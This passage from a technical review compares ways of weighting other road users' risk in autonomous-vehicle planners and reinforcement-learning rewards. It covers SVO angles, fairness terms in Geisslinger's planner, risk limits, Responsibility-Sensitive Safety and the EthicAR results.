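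Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used the angle to predict human drivers and plan around them. In their model, each driver has its own angle and maximises the weighted reward that the angle defines. The model solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver would gain by changing only its own plan. They inferred the rewards from recorded traffic. These can include delay, comfort, progress and the distance between cars, while separate constraints handle safety. As with the courteous car, the reward function is learned, and the vehicle plans its own driving.

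To estimate a driver's angle, the model predicts a path for each candidate angle and sees which prediction matches what the driver does. The test set was 92 merges on US Highway 101. The simplest method treated other drivers as obstacles that keep to their lanes, and its squared position error serves as the yardstick:

| How the model treats other drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| As moving obstacles | 1.000 |
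| As players in a game, all egoistic | 0.947 |
| As players, each with the best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| As players, each with an angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The main result is a 25% reduction in error, but some of that comes from modelling the merge as a game. Adding the angle cuts the error by a fifth compared with the egoistic game.

Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them. They report that in laboratory studies of people in general, about half are prosocial and about 40% individualistic. Together, these findings don't show how altruistic individual drivers are, because the social value orientation estimated during a merge describes the manoeuvre better than the person. In one of the merges, a driver looks egoistic after two seconds, more prosocial after five, when they drop back to open a gap, and egoistic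 again once they have closed it. Psychologists treat the orientation as a stable trait, and de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra tested that premise on 495 people over six months in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (2022).

That may be good enough for prediction, which is much of the point. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving automated vehicles. In 57% of them, a human driver had rear-ended the automated vehicle, often after it did something the driver hadn't expected. The researchers want the vehicle to behave as people expect, which can include merging competitively, though they also see reasons to make it prosocial. A single angle has to serve two different aims, copying people and protecting them.

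The same angle, φ, has been used in reinforcement learning. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) trains policies on a mixture of each vehicle's own reward and its neighbours', with φ ranging from −90° to 90°. The policy receives φ as an extra input, so the same network can drive at different settings. *Learn2Drive* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to control a car's acceleration, balancing the car's energy use against the steadiness of the traffic behind it.

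Papers differ in how they turn the angle φ into weights. Liu and colleagues use cos φ and sin φ, which preserve the angle's meaning in psychology, but suggest cos²φ and sin²φ for weights that sum to one. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* simulates its human drivers with MOBIL and replaces p with sin φ, leaving the driver's own gain at full weight. An angle of 30° therefore gives an exchange ratio of 0.58 in the usual form, 0.33 in the squared form and 0.50 in the MOBIL form. In the MOBIL form, even a driver at 90°, nominally a pure altruist, gives the followers only as much weight as themselves.

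### Rewarding welfare or charging for change

The SVO formula rewards a vehicle when others do well, whoever is responsible, while the courtesy term penalizes it only for making someone worse off than in the comparison world. Sun and colleagues considered penalizing the car for the other driver's whole cost but decided against it, because that would penalize the car for trouble it hadn't caused and might make it too conservative.

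However, the two designs can rank plans differently only when the car can make someone better off than in the comparison world, because a welfare term rewards that help and the courtesy term doesn't. If another driver will lose 5 points whatever the car does, subtracting those 5 points lowers every plan's reward equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Take some invented risks. The ego vehicle is on a motorway, and a driver on the ramp beside it is running out of road. If the ego vehicle carries on, its own risk is 1 and the other driver's is 6. If it brakes to make room, its own risk rises to 3, because of the traffic behind, and the other driver's falls to 1. At β = 1 the costs are:

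| What the reward charges for | Carry on | Make room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other driver's whole risk | 1 + 6 = 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | make room |
| Any increase over the car carrying on | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | carry on |
| Any increase over the most helpful car | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 0 = 3 | make room |

Under the first rule, the vehicle makes room whenever β is above 0.4. It never does under the second rule, however high β is, because that rule compares each action with carrying on and gives no reward for helping.

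The third rule agrees with the first whatever the numbers. No plan can leave the other driver with less risk than the most helpful plan does, so the "max" in the formula never changes the result, and the rule just subtracts a constant from the other driver's risk. One of Sun and colleagues' three versions of courtesy is therefore equivalent to a welfare term. MOBIL also behaves like a welfare term because, although it measures changes from staying in lane, it counts gains as well as losses.

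The concern about counting trouble the car didn't cause is more serious in training than in planning, because risks that a policy can't influence make its reward noisier. Subtracting a good baseline removes some of this noise, but it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, which is hard after a real or simulated crash.

Apart from noise, the choice depends on whether a vehicle should help people it hasn't endangered. If it should, the designer should reward welfare. If it only has to avoid making things worse, the second rule correctly lets it continue, and the driver on the ramp has to manage without its help.

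### Adding neighbours up or averaging them

When several people are nearby, the weight on each depends on whether the reward averages their risks or adds them, much as it did in Kessler and colleagues' planner and the 2018 planner. If the reward averages the risks to eight neighbours at λ = 1/2, each neighbour counts one eighth as much as the ego vehicle.

Averaging risk across neighbours can make the ego vehicle more willing to endanger one of them just because more vehicles are nearby. Suppose a manoeuvre puts a risk of 8 on one neighbour and none on anyone else, and saves the ego vehicle time worth 3. At β = 1, with two neighbours in range, the average risk is 4 and the vehicle holds back. With eight in range, the average is 1 and it goes ahead, although the danger to the one neighbour is the same.

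A sum doesn't dilute danger the way an average does. When the terms are risks of injury, a sum is also the natural choice, because two people in danger should count for more than one. It works less well for speed or comfort. On a busy road, small gains in speed for a dozen nearby cars can add up to more than the penalty for a crash. An average at least keeps the others' term on the same scale in light and heavy traffic.

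In learned driving, one 2021 method averages over the neighbours that a vehicle can observe, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024). *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* instead adds up the human drivers' speeds or similar benefits, dividing each by a power of the distance. With a power of one, a driver 40 metres away counts half as much as one 20 metres away. This is a reasonable guess about whom the vehicle can affect, but not a reasonable weight on injury, because a driver who crashes 40 metres away is hurt just as badly as one who crashes nearby.

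### What the weight has going for it

The main argument for including harm to others in the reward is that a learner can't respond to what its reward omits. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) illustrates this with a game, unrelated to driving, in which agents harm their neighbours but not themselves. Agents that learn only from their own rewards end up in a tragedy of the commons, where each does what suits it and the group does badly. When the learning signal includes the neighbours' rewards, they find the best joint outcome. In another of the paper's games, an agent's choice affects itself as strongly as its neighbours, much like a crash between two similar cars, so its own reward already reflects the harm.

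*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, which uses fixed rules and no learning, found that courtesy could also benefit the courteous vehicles themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. But it found a trade-off in moderate and heavy traffic, where its "altruism" strategy was safer than its "egoism" strategy at the same level of courtesy but moved traffic less well.

A single weight is also convenient. An engineer can raise it, retrain the policy and see what changes (the results come later), and an outsider can ask what it is. Schwarting and colleagues see it as an advantage that one variable adds nuanced cooperation. But the outsider would also need to know the units of each term to judge whether the weight is large. In Sun and colleagues' fit to human driving, for example, the weight on courtesy was about 98,900, compared with 1 for distance from the target lane.

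Human driving also supports a weight above zero. Drivers brake to let others in, and models that include some concern for others predict their behaviour better. This evidence doesn't establish how large the weight should be. Sun and colleagues warn that a model of how people drive may not be what a car should optimise for, and suggest a higher weight than people use, particularly when the car is empty. The human evidence here all concerns gaps, braking and delay, so it is suggestive at best for a weight on injury, like the one in Li and Okhrin's "ethical" cost.

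Putting more weight on others doesn't always help them. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, consider a car that must change lanes to get past a stopped vehicle, and a second car already in that lane. Each scores 1 if it goes first and 0 if it gives way. If a car puts weight 1 − λ on its own score and λ on the other's, it prefers to go first when λ is below 1/2 and to give way when λ is above 1/2. Two cars with random weights clash half the time, by both going or both waiting. If the trade-off is instead written as an exchange ratio between 0 and 1, they always clash, because neither car ever prefers to give way. Geary and Gouk reduced the clashes to 39% by having each planner take the other car's weight into account, assuming it knows that weight.

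### Reckless drivers and selfish ones

Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, object to representing a driver's social preference with a single number. A selfish driver cares about their own safety but not other people's, while a reckless driver cares about neither. Both endanger other people, and a model with only one number can fail to distinguish them.

An invented case shows how. Overtaking now would put a risk of 4 on the driver and 4 on someone else, and save time worth 3. A careful egoist, at φ = 0, stays back, because 4 is more than 3. A reckless driver who feels only half of every risk overtakes, because 2 is less than 3. Now suppose an automated car watches the reckless driver and assumes that everyone feels risk in full. The only angles between −90° and 90° that explain the overtaking are those at which

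4 cos φ + 4 sin φ < 3

and that means φ below about −13°. The car concludes that the driver is mildly competitive, someone who would give up a little to make others worse off. It may then expect hostility in situations where the reckless driver would happily let it in. The same confusion might account for some of the competitiveness that Schwarting and colleagues found in merging drivers, who were in a hurry because their lane was ending.

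Tian and colleagues also object that the usual formula gives a driver a stake in everything another driver wants, including where they are going, which nobody else on the road can see. Their remedy splits each driver's reward in two. One part covers safety, comfort and orderly driving, which others can infer. The other is the private task, such as reaching a particular lane. Concern for others applies only to the first part:

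reward = m × (cos φ × own safety and comfort + sin φ × others' safety and comfort) + own task

They write λ for m, but here λ is already the weight on others. A driver with a low m will risk anyone's safety, including their own, to get the task done. A driver with a high m and φ at zero is a careful egoist.

They tested the formula by generating traffic scenarios from recorded driving, and did not train a driving policy with it. The measure of conflict was the share of scenarios in which the TTC fell below 4 seconds:

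| m | φ | Scenarios with TTC below 4 s | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0° | 67.27% | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 45° | 63.64% | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | −45° | 72.73% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 65.45% | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0° | 69.09% | 0.69 |

Lowering m clearly makes drivers pursue their task harder, but the evidence that φ controls conflict is weak. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/55, so there were probably 55 scenarios, and close encounters fell only from 37 with egoistic drivers to 35 with prosocial ones.

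The conceptual point holds despite the small sample, but it matters more for interpreting other drivers' behavior than for designing a vehicle. A designer doesn't have to infer the weight a vehicle puts on its own safety, because the designer sets that too. In the merge example, halving m has the same effect as doubling the delay charge c. With c at 2, that raises the λ needed to make the vehicle wait from 1/2 to 5/6.

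Even with private goals left out, Tian and colleagues' formula adds others' safety to their comfort, lane-keeping and steady speed, so a smoother ride for one neighbour can offset danger to another. Neither m nor φ limits how much of that danger one person may face.

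## The case for fairness principles and risk limits in place of a single weight

A single weight on other road users' risk controls how much their combined risk counts, but not how that risk is divided among them. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system designed to minimise crashes overall could still shift harm from people in vehicles to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describe a planner designed to prevent this. It scores each path on how much risk it creates and how evenly it spreads that risk, and it rejects paths whose risk exceeds a fixed limit if a safer one is available. The planner doesn't learn to drive, but a designer could use the same scores in a reward function.

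### How the planner chooses a path

The planner generates candidate paths for the next two seconds and estimates every road user's risk on each. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, using checks such as whether the vehicle could physically follow the path, whether it would hit anything and whether the risk stays under a maximum. It then scores the paths in the highest level that contains any, follows the best-scoring one for a tenth of a second and starts again.

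If some paths pass every check, the score adds up costs for risk, mobility and comfort. If none does, only risk counts. The risk cost is itself a weighted sum, and its first part, the Bayes term, is the average risk:

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Minimising this is the utilitarian choice, and with one other road user it amounts to λ = 1/2. Like any average, it counts danger to one person for less when more people are nearby. The equality term is the average gap between two parties' risks:

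sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs / number of pairs

The maximin term ignores probability and takes the worst harm that anyone could suffer:

(largest H)^k

Geisslinger and colleagues base the maximin principle on John Rawls' theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off. Harm is usually much larger than risk because it leaves out the small probability of a crash, so an exponent k of at least 1 scales harm down.

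Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis on the same planner, uses three invented choices to show why none of these terms is enough alone:

| Term used alone | Option it picks | Option it turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one person, none for the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each |
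| Equality | certain harm of 1.0 for both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one person, none for the other |
| Maximin | certain harm of 0.6 for one person and 0.5 for the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each |

A fourth term reduces the weight on people responsible for the danger by multiplying their risk in the Bayes average by 1 − r, where r ranges from 0 to just under 1. The planner detects rule-breaking by mapping where each road user could legally go in the next few moments, and holds them responsible for a collision outside that area. A driver who runs into the vehicle ahead is also responsible. Every motor vehicle gets a small r for the danger its mass poses, however well its driver behaves. Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how large r should be for each kind of violation.

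None of these terms covers collisions between other road users. The planner assigns each road user only the risk of colliding with the self-driving car, and Geisslinger justifies this by assuming that crashes between others don't depend on the car's path. That assumption fails when the car merges and causes vehicles behind it to collide with each other.

### When fairness makes a vehicle endanger itself

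Suppose there is one other road user, whose risk O is greater than the ego vehicle's risk E. With a weight of b on the Bayes term and e on the equality term, the two terms add up to

b × (E + O)/2 + e × (O − E) = (b/2 − e) × E + (b/2 + e) × O

When the other party is at greater risk, the equality term moves weight from the ego vehicle's risk to the other party's. Dividing by b gives the λ form, with λ = 1/2 + e/b. If the ego vehicle is at greater risk, the signs reverse and λ = 1/2 − e/b.

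The weight shifts towards whoever is worse off, which a fixed λ can't do. Around a heavy truck, raising λ could make a small car less careful, but raising e increases the weight on the small car's own risk.

But if e is greater than b/2, the ego vehicle's risk has a negative weight. For example, two paths might both put a risk of 4 on a cyclist, while one puts a risk of 1 on the ego vehicle and the other a risk of 3. With b and e both at 1, the safer path scores 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 and the more dangerous one scores 3.5 + 1 = 4.5. The planner picks the path with the lower score, which puts its own passengers in more danger without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A rule that values equal shares for their own sake can favour making the better-off worse off even when nobody benefits.

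The threshold is the same however many people are nearby. Among n parties, the one at lowest risk has a weight of (b − 2e)/n, which also turns negative when e exceeds b/2.

The planner has less scope for levelling down when only one crash is possible, because both parties share the same collision probability and making the crash more likely always raises the cost. But harm to people in a vehicle also depends on where the impact lands. Suppose a motorcyclist is about to hit the ego vehicle and would be equally hurt by striking its front or its door, while its passengers would be hurt more by an impact at the door. If e is above b/2 and the paths are otherwise equal, the planner would choose the path on which the motorcyclist hits the door.

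In their own simulations, Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight, so e was twice the threshold. Geisslinger later took the weights from an online survey of 247 people, most of them men and many in their twenties. Each person answered nine questions about how to divide risk between two strangers, and the average answers gave weights of 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. With these weights, e is safely below b/2:

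| Weights | Ego's weight when the other party is at greater risk | Other party's weight | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only (b = 1, e = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Survey (b = 0.53, e = 0.12) | 0.145 | 0.385 | 0.73 |
| Equal (b = e = 1/3) | −0.17 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The table leaves out the maximin term. In the cyclist example, if the cyclist's possible harm is the greatest on both paths, the term would make no difference.

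Responsibility introduces a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues keep r below 1 so that the planner never benefits from raising the risk to someone at fault. This works for the Bayes term but overlooks the equality term. If a truck driver is at fault but less exposed than the ego vehicle's passengers, the weight on the driver's risk is

(b/2) × (1 − r) − e

With the survey weights, this is negative for any r above about 0.55. The planner would then rate a path higher for endangering the truck driver more, even if the path made nobody safer. A designer could prevent this by limiting r further or by applying the discount to the equality term too.

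### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public set of driving problems. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and others were written by hand to be dangerous. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the surrounding traffic follows fixed movements and can't react to the ego vehicle. They compared the planner with a selfish version, which minimises only the ego vehicle's risk, and a standard version with no risk term.

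With equal weights, the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower than under the selfish version, while the ego vehicle's were similar. But the total harm to other road users from the crashes that occurred was about the same under both.

Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also tried each term alone. Harm here is the estimated probability of a serious injury, so each total is roughly the number of serious injuries to expect across all 2,000 scenarios:

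| Planner | Ego vehicle | People in other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no risk term | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

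The combined planner more than halved harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish planner. But harm to people in other vehicles rose by about a third, and total harm fell by only 2%.

The Bayes term alone did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists as all three terms together, and had a slightly lower total. This weakens the case for fairness principles, because the Bayes term is a single weight that counts everyone equally. Adding the other two terms reduced serious injuries to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 in 2,000 scenarios. With so few crashes, even some of the larger differences could be due to chance.

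Using the equality principle alone can lead to levelling down. Compared with the Bayes planner, it raised harm to the ego vehicle by 58% while lowering combined harm to everyone else by about 1%. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell, but harm to people in other vehicles rose by nearly as much. Maximin alone caused nearly as much harm as ignoring risk altogether, and more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did. Because maximin ignores probability, it can accept a likely crash to avoid a remote chance of a slightly more severe one.

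The cap on acceptable risk made more difference than the fairness terms. Adding a cap of 10⁻⁵ to the combined planner cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, or 21%, and left each group's share of the harm roughly unchanged.

In one of Geisslinger's examples, the ego vehicle is behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. Without a cap on risk, the planner accepts more risk the further it falls below its target speed, and it overtakes. With a cap of 10⁻⁷, it stays behind the scooter, because every overtaking path exceeds the limit and saving time can't make up for that. The planner has to look far enough ahead, though, because with a horizon of one second instead of two, it couldn't properly assess the danger of overtaking.

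Tightening the cap can reduce safety. At 10⁻⁶, total harm rose again to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that slowing down or stopping can cause crashes in these simulations because the other vehicles never react. When the standard planner had a cap but no risk term, tightening the cap from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ raised the average risk by about a fifth, probably because the planner had no means of favouring the least dangerous path when none met the limit.

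### The critique of the principles

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) write in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that Kirchmair and Paulo objected that some of the principles are taken out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

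The complaint about context applies most clearly to maximin. Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions and with people's prospects over a whole life. In the planner, the worst-off person is whoever would be hurt most in a collision, however unlikely that collision is, so someone else in the scene may be in much greater danger.

The principles also conflict with each other. Geisslinger compared the paths chosen under each principle and found scenarios where, for every pair of principles, the paths were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

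Geisslinger's discussion of the principles in the thesis doesn't answer the two critics by name, but it gives two reasons for the approach. Each principle gives unacceptable results in some cases, which is a reason to combine them, and an engineer can improve on existing planners without a complete and consistent ethical theory. This is a fair defence of using several principles, but it doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between them. That depends on the weights, and the designer has to choose three of them, so the approach doesn't remove the worry about letting a chosen number decide.

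Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the planner ignores differences between the two sides of a collision. This is wrong about severity, since the harm model uses both parties' masses and has a separate curve for pedestrians and cyclists. But they are right that the planner doesn't model what other road users know about the ego vehicle. For example, a driver with the ego vehicle in their blind spot is less able to predict its next move.

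Their own planner includes that uncertainty and averages the ego vehicle's risk and other people's, with no equality or maximin term. Compared with an egoistic planner in 683 scenarios, it raised the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7% to 9% and lowered other people's by 8% to 22%. This again suggests that equal weighting can achieve much of the redistribution the fairness terms are meant to produce.

A cost built from risks can't capture some moral distinctions. Hölzer discusses a later book by Paulo and Kirchmair, who accept that a vehicle may swerve away from a large group even if this endangers a smaller one. But they reject deliberately driving a small car with one passenger into the path of a runaway vehicle to save five pedestrians. Both actions endanger fewer people to save more. If the probabilities and injuries are the same, the Bayes, equality and maximin terms are also the same for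 both actions.

### Limits built into training

Constrained reinforcement learning, which Li and Okhrin use, builds a limit into training. The limit applies to the policy's expected total risk over a drive, with later risk counting for less. The policy learns to maximise the combined score

reward − μ × (risk − limit)

where the multiplier μ is the price of risk. While the policy's risk is above the limit, the algorithm raises μ. When the risk is below the limit, it lowers μ, though never below zero.

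In the merge example, the risks to the ego vehicle and others add up to 8 for merging (2 + 6) and 4 for waiting (3 + 1). If the delay penalty is 10 and the sum of the risks is limited to 5, the policy merges when μ is zero. This breaks the limit, so μ rises. Once μ passes 2.5, avoiding 4 units of risk is worth more than avoiding the delay, so the policy waits. The risk is then below the limit, so μ falls until merging scores better again. Ideally, training settles on a policy that merges one time in four, which brings the average risk to exactly 5.

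If the designer doubles the delay penalty, μ settles at twice its previous value and the average risk stays at 5. Under the λ form, any delay penalty above 5 made the vehicle merge every time, whatever the weight on others. The advantage of a limit is that a larger reward for speed can't push the risk above it.

But the limit applies to average risk, and the policy's average reaches that limit. Whenever it merges, the people around it still face a risk of 6. Geisslinger and colleagues' cap would reject such a merge if its risk exceeded the maximum and the planner had a safer path. The multiplier also gives no incentive to reduce risk much below the limit, because μ falls to zero there. Only the ordinary crash penalty in the reward encourages further caution.

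A limit on summed risk doesn't remove the exchange ratio either. If the limited quantity is ego risk + β × others' risk, the score becomes

reward − μ × ego risk − μβ × others' risk + μ × limit

For any value of μ, a unit of others' risk counts β times as much as a unit of the ego vehicle's, and in a plain sum β is 1. The policy can meet the limit by reducing risk to its own passengers or to a pedestrian, whichever slows its progress less. Li and Okhrin use a single measure for everyone's risk, so their limit doesn't guarantee any particular group a share of the protection.

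To avoid a fixed ratio, the designer needs a separate limit for each side, with its own multiplier:

reward − μ_ego × (ego risk − ego limit) − μ_others × (others' risk − others' limit)

The exchange ratio is now μ_others / μ_ego, and training sets it according to which limit is harder to meet. Suppose the merging ego vehicle's own average risk may be at most 3 and the average risk to others at most 2. The policy can merge one time in five, which brings the average risk to others to exactly 2 and the ego vehicle's to 2.8, below its limit. In this traffic, μ_ego therefore falls to zero and only risk to others is penalized. On a road full of heavy trucks, only the ego vehicle's own risk might be penalized instead.

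The risk to "others" is also a sum across different road users, so a lower risk to other drivers can offset a higher risk to cyclists. A designer who wants to prevent this needs a separate limit on the risk to cyclists.

Separate limits give poor guidance when the policy can't meet both. Both multipliers keep rising until progress hardly matters, which is reasonable. But their ratio, which sets how the policy trades one risk against the other, then depends on how far the policy exceeds each limit and how quickly the algorithm raises each multiplier, rather than on a deliberate choice.

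### Ranking road users

Another way to avoid weights is to rank road users by priority and reduce their collision risks in that order, as in an earlier framework that Li and Okhrin describe. This is called lexicographic minimisation because it works like dictionary order, where words are sorted by their first letter and the second is used only to break ties. With pedestrians ranked first and cyclists second, a planner would keep the paths with the lowest risk to pedestrians, then choose from those the ones with the lowest risk to cyclists. If speed is ranked last, the planner would never accept extra risk to anyone to save time.

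The order is easy to state and check, and it needs no exchange ratio. But exact ties between estimated risks are rare. If one path puts a risk of 1.00 on a pedestrian and none on a cyclist, and another puts 0.99 on the pedestrian and 5 on the cyclist, the planner must choose the second, because it never compares the cyclist's risk unless the pedestrian's risks are tied.

A designer can fix this by treating nearly equal risks as ties. With a tolerance of 0.05, the planner would choose the path that spares the cyclist. But the tolerance is another number that sets how much extra risk to a pedestrian is acceptable to protect someone else. Ranking works better for Geisslinger and colleagues' validity levels, which rank staying under the risk limit above speed and comfort without ranking one group of people above another.

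### Duties of distance and right of way

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model proposed by Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. The model gives a vehicle duties instead of a sum of risks to minimise. The vehicle must keep a safe distance from the one ahead, leave enough room when it cuts in, and take care where its view is limited. It must not insist on its right of way when another driver fails to yield, and it must avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

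The following distance comes from a bad case in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The vehicle behind accelerates throughout its response time t and then brakes more gently:

safe gap = v_rear × t + ½at² + (v_rear + at)² / (2 × gentle braking) − v_front² / (2 × hard braking)

Here a is the acceleration during the response time, and a negative result counts as zero. If both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s², the gap is about 43 metres. If the gap becomes too short, the vehicle must brake at the gentle rate or harder.

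These checks don't have to be learned, but a developer can also apply them to a learned policy's actions, whatever weight its reward puts on others. A policy that has learned to follow too closely would still have to brake. Investigators could judge the vehicle's conduct from recorded positions and speeds without estimating anyone's injuries, which also makes the approach attractive for legal rules.

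The choice of braking assumptions still involves a trade-off between safety and traffic flow. Assuming that the vehicle behind can also brake at 8 m/s² shrinks the safe gap in the example from 43 metres to 14. The formula also leaves out mass and injury, so for the same speeds and braking assumptions it requires the same distance behind a motorcycle as behind a truck, although a motorcyclist is far more likely to be hurt.

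Early research cited by Geisslinger suggests that vehicles relying only on rules of responsibility could also put avoiding blame ahead of avoiding accidents. The last of Mobileye's duties reduces this danger by requiring a vehicle to avoid a crash even when someone else is at fault, but only if it can do so without causing another crash. The duty doesn't cover a case where a child runs into the road and the vehicle can miss the child only by hitting a cyclist.

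Hölzer proposes that in such cases the vehicle should brake by default rather than swerve. This rule is easy to check, and it keeps the vehicle from steering into someone who was out of danger. However, some crashes will be more severe than if the vehicle had swerved. Hard braking can also endanger others, since a driver following too closely may hit the vehicle from behind.

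## Whether a vehicle trained to protect itself also protects others

Most collisions involve two parties, so a vehicle that avoids them for its own sake also spares the people it would have hit. Adding others' risk to the reward is useful only if it protects them further. Two studies directly compare counting only the vehicle's own risk with counting others' risk too. Li and Okhrin trained driving policies with no risk term, with the ego vehicle's risk alone, and with everyone's risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues compared similar settings in a planner that doesn't learn. Both studies weigh estimated crash risk but not other drivers' speed or comfort.

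### One policy, three ideas of risk

At each step, Li and Okhrin's policy, EthicAR, picks a speed, a sideways shift and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach both. Conventional software then plots a smooth path and follows it. The policy observes the eight nearest vehicles and up to four pedestrians or cyclists, and its network has a memory, so it can use their recent movements.

The vehicle was trained in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and tested on 75 others. Every version had the same basic reward, which gave points for speed, progress and arrival and deducted 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The "standard" version had no risk term. The "selfish" version added a penalty based on the ego vehicle's risk of injury, and the "ethical" version added one based on everyone's. Following Geisslinger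 and colleagues, the ethical penalty gives equal weight to the average risk, the inequality of risk and the worst possible harm, so it isn't a plain sum of risks and doesn't correspond to any single λ.

Li and Okhrin applied these costs in two ways. The simpler was to subtract the cost from the reward, which is the closest thing in the study to a weighted reward. The other was to train under a constraint that limited the expected cost of a drive to 1.0, 0.75 or 0.6. Risk is close to zero most of the time, so the few dangerous moments would normally have little effect on what the car learns. To counter this, the full version of EthicAR also replays the most surprising moments more often during training.

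The table gives the average risk in the test scenes, with standard deviations:

| Training method | Risk counted | Risk to others | Risk to ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward only | none | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Cost subtracted from reward | ego's | 0.164 ± 0.112 | 0.040 ± 0.012 |
| Cost subtracted from reward | everyone's | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
| Limit of 1.0 | ego's | 0.119 ± 0.116 | 0.025 ± 0.011 |
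| Limit of 1.0 | everyone's | 0.099 ± 0.076 | 0.031 ± 0.012 |
| Limit of 0.75 | ego's | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.044 ± 0.023 |
| Limit of 0.75 | everyone's | 0.088 ± 0.088 | 0.031 ± 0.017 |
| Limit of 0.6 | ego's | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Limit of 0.6 | everyone's | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

The first three rows make the cleanest comparison, because only the cost changes. Counting the ego vehicle's own risk cut the risk to others by 59%, from 0.398 to 0.164. Counting everyone's risk instead brought it down by only another 0.006. Under the strictest limit, the selfish policy reached 0.099 and the ethical one 0.071, so about nine-tenths of the total improvement over the standard policy came without counting others at all. (Part of that improvement may come from the constrained training itself, which the standard policy didn't have.)

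One test scene suggests why a risk term for the ego vehicle alone also helps others so much. The ego vehicle and an oncoming car are both about to turn left. The standard policy lets the other car go first but keeps approaching until the TTC is 0.4 seconds and the other car's risk reaches 0.7. They don't touch, so the crash penalty never applies. A risk term penalizes the near miss, so even one that covers only the ego vehicle's injuries encourages the policy to slow down earlier. That lowers the probability of a collision, which is the same for both parties.

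In another scene, the ego vehicle is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard policy squeezes past, while EthicAR stays behind and keeps the highest risk to others at about 0.1. In two further scenes, the standard policy collides with a turning car, while EthicAR gives way even though the ego vehicle has the right of way. These scenes are good evidence for a risk term. But Li and Okhrin compare EthicAR here with the standard policy and with cut-down versions of EthicAR, not with the selfish policy, so the scenes don't show what counting the risk to others adds.

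### How much of the ethical policy's advantage is real

The standard deviations look alarming, since those for risk to others are often about as large as the averages. They describe how much risk varies from one drive to another, though, and an average over many drives is steadier than that. If each figure covers the 75 test scenes, the standard error of the difference between two policies is roughly

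√((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 75)

A difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to come from the choice of test scenes alone.

| Comparison of risk to others | Difference | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| No risk term or ego risk, subtracted from reward | 0.234 | 9.7 |
| Ego or everyone's risk, subtracted from reward | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| Ego or everyone's risk, limit of 1.0 | 0.020 | 1.2 |
| Ego or everyone's risk, limit of 0.75 | 0.069 | 3.8 |
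| Ego or everyone's risk, limit of 0.6 | 0.028 | 2.4 |

By this measure, including some risk term clearly helps, and the ethical policy still leads at two of the three limits.

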